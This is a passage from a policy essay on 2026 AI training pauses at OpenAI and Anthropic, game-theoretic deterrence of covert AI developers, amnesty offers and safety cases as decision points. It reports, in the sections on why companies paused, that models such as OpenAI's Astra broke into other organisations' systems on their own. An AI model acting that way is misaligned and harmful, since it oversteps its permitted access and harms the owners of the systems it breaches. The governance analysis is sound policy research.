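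None of these decisions changed the largest spending commitments. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than the year before. That figure dates from the spring, before the pauses, so it can't show how the four companies responded to them, only how much hardware was already on its way. A developer that stops one kind of training for two weeks still has all its chips when it resumes, and will soon have more.

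### Why the companies paused

Incidents and test results prompted all the summer and autumn pauses. OpenAI said it slowed down in August because of the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that Astra might be able to break into well-protected systems on its own. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) starts from break-ins by the company's own models. Fortune (2026) noted in September that both companies blamed reinforcement-learning environments for part of the problem. This explains why they paused that stage of training and left others running.

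There is less evidence that governments caused the pauses. OpenAI's own safety framework required it to slow work on Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), and a White House official said the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plan to delay the release. This suggests that OpenAI decided first. Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt development of ChatGPT only in late September, after OpenAI had paused its most advanced training. Fear of lawsuits or new laws may still have contributed to the pauses.

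Employees clearly influenced the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, since OpenAI scrapped its release over concerns that researchers raised during testing. The effect of resignations is less clear. Several senior safety staff had recently left OpenAI when it announced the August pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), but none of the companies' statements mentions them. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, quit and publicly criticised the pace of launches (The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*). His essay appeared on 3 October, two days after training resumed, so it can't have caused the September pause.

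Rivals mostly pushed the other way. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI said from the beginning it would eventually release Astra. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra days before Anthropic's stock market debut, though the timing may be a coincidence. One rival's restraint can make another's easier, but that doesn't seem to explain OpenAI's first pause, because Anthropic didn't announce its own pause until 31 August, after OpenAI had restarted its large run.

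These cases are poor evidence of how a developer would respond to pressure from a hostile coalition. OpenAI and Anthropic weren't hiding, and each decided for itself what to stop and when to resume. They also had a selfish reason to pause, since an agent that breaks into other companies' computers creates legal trouble for its owner. Every pause whose length is known lasted days or weeks, and no company gave up the goal of building more capable models. Companies are also more likely to announce that they held back than that they considered it and carried on.

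### Does a hidden project harden sooner?

In some ways a covert developer is freer to change its mind than one working openly, because it has no customers waiting for the model and has made no public promises. As long as nobody has found the project, the developer can shut it down without admitting anything.

But a covert developer also has less to gain by stopping. An open developer that cancels a run can rent out its chips, which in the earlier example would bring in $430 million over 90 days. A covert developer can't rent out its chips without revealing them. Finishing the run costs it only electricity and staff, though the risk of discovery grows as the run continues. The officials who approved the project may expect prison if it is discovered, and secrecy keeps away outsiders who might have told them the project was failing.

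Discovery can make a developer even less responsive to pressure. Suppose the coalition imposes its penalty of 80 for the breach itself, whether or not the developer finishes. In the first example, the developer then ends up with 60 if it finishes and −80 if it stops, so it is 140 better off finishing, the same as with no penalty. A coalition needs to save most of the punishment for developers that continue. If the penalty were 20 for starting and another 180 for finishing, the developer would lose 20 by stopping and 60 by finishing, so it would stop.

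A covert developer therefore probably stops yielding to pressure sooner than an open one, perhaps when it diverts its first chips, since doing so is already a breach. Attacking the project may not stop it, as some governments continued their nuclear programmes after an attack.

### Amnesty and shared benefits

A coalition can also make stopping more attractive by offering the developer an amnesty for the breach and a share in the benefits of legal AI. In the first example, the developer that is 80% finished gains 60 by continuing under a penalty of 80, so an offer worth slightly more than 60 should persuade it to stop.

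Such an offer makes it a little more attractive to start cheating. A developer that is never caught makes 60 (160 − 100). One that the coalition catches at the 80% mark, and that finishes anyway, loses 20 overall, so without an offer a developer starts only if it puts the chance of being caught below 75%. If it expects an offer of 61, it loses 19 if caught, and the threshold rises to 76%. If it expects 80, it gets back everything it spent, and even certain detection no longer deters it. A coalition should therefore offer just enough to stop the project and always less than the developer has spent.

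If the prize is large enough, no amnesty offer can persuade a developer to stop without also leading others to start projects just to collect it. If the model is worth 1,000, for example, the offer has to exceed 900. Amnesty is much better suited to a company or government that wants a commercial advantage than to one that expects to dominate the world.

The coalition may not have to pay the whole amount itself. An amnesty could let the developer use its hidden chips legally if it declared them and told the coalition where they were. At $2 per chip-hour, 100,000 H100s could then earn about $1.75 billion a year.

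The developer still has to believe the offer. Eight years after Libya gave up its nuclear programme, NATO's air campaign helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. North Korean officials have cited his fate as a reason to keep their nuclear weapons. A government that hands over its chips would want some benefits at once and others spread over many years, so that the coalition has something to lose by breaking its word.

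A deal is worth less to the coalition once the model is finished, because the developer could accept the benefits and still keep a copy of the weights.

### Safety cases as a point of decision

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents, ideally safety cases, before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already extended the idea from deploying AI systems to developing them. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" because nobody yet knows how to make them as rigorous for AI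 as for aviation or nuclear power.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a summary by 卜, describes the process. The team that wants to train writes the case. Someone from another team looks for weaknesses in it, estimates the risk independently, and writes a dissent, and the training team has to reply. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If staff later find something that undermines the case, such as a new security flaw, they have to begin pausing every run that relied on that case.

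This would give outsiders a fixed point at which to apply pressure, because the run would stop there unless somebody could justify continuing. Without such a point, a run continues until somebody finds a reason to stop it, and the remaining cost of finishing it falls every week. The guidelines apply the same principle to alarms. In August, OpenAI expected its staff to pause suspicious activity if they couldn't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. Under the September guidelines, training would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time.

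The independent dissent is also a sensible guard against escalation of commitment, since Staw's students were more cautious about choices other people had made. The vetoes are weaker protection, because a chief scientist or head of research may well have approved the project, and all the reviewers work for a company that needs new models. Thezvi would also give board members and ordinary technical staff a veto, and doubts that even the full list of measures would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

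OpenAI has since described similar gates. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. The company says its new requirements slow releases. But its own staff carry out these reviews, and it says only that its safety advisers and a board committee "may" examine the results.

A shared rule would reduce developers' fear of falling behind. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to set up a common standards body by early 2027. OpenAI later proposed agreed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards at each step, according to the AI-assisted summary *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The proposal did not specify where the first limit would be or how a developer would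 pass the check.

A coalition could write such a check into an agreement and give the veto to inspectors from more than one country. It should also require the case before the main run, because OpenAI's guidelines apply to reinforcement learning, which begins after a base model already exists. Inspectors who found a large run without an approved case could then order a halt without first proving that the model was dangerous. A covert developer would not submit a case, so the rule would help only after the coalition had found the run.
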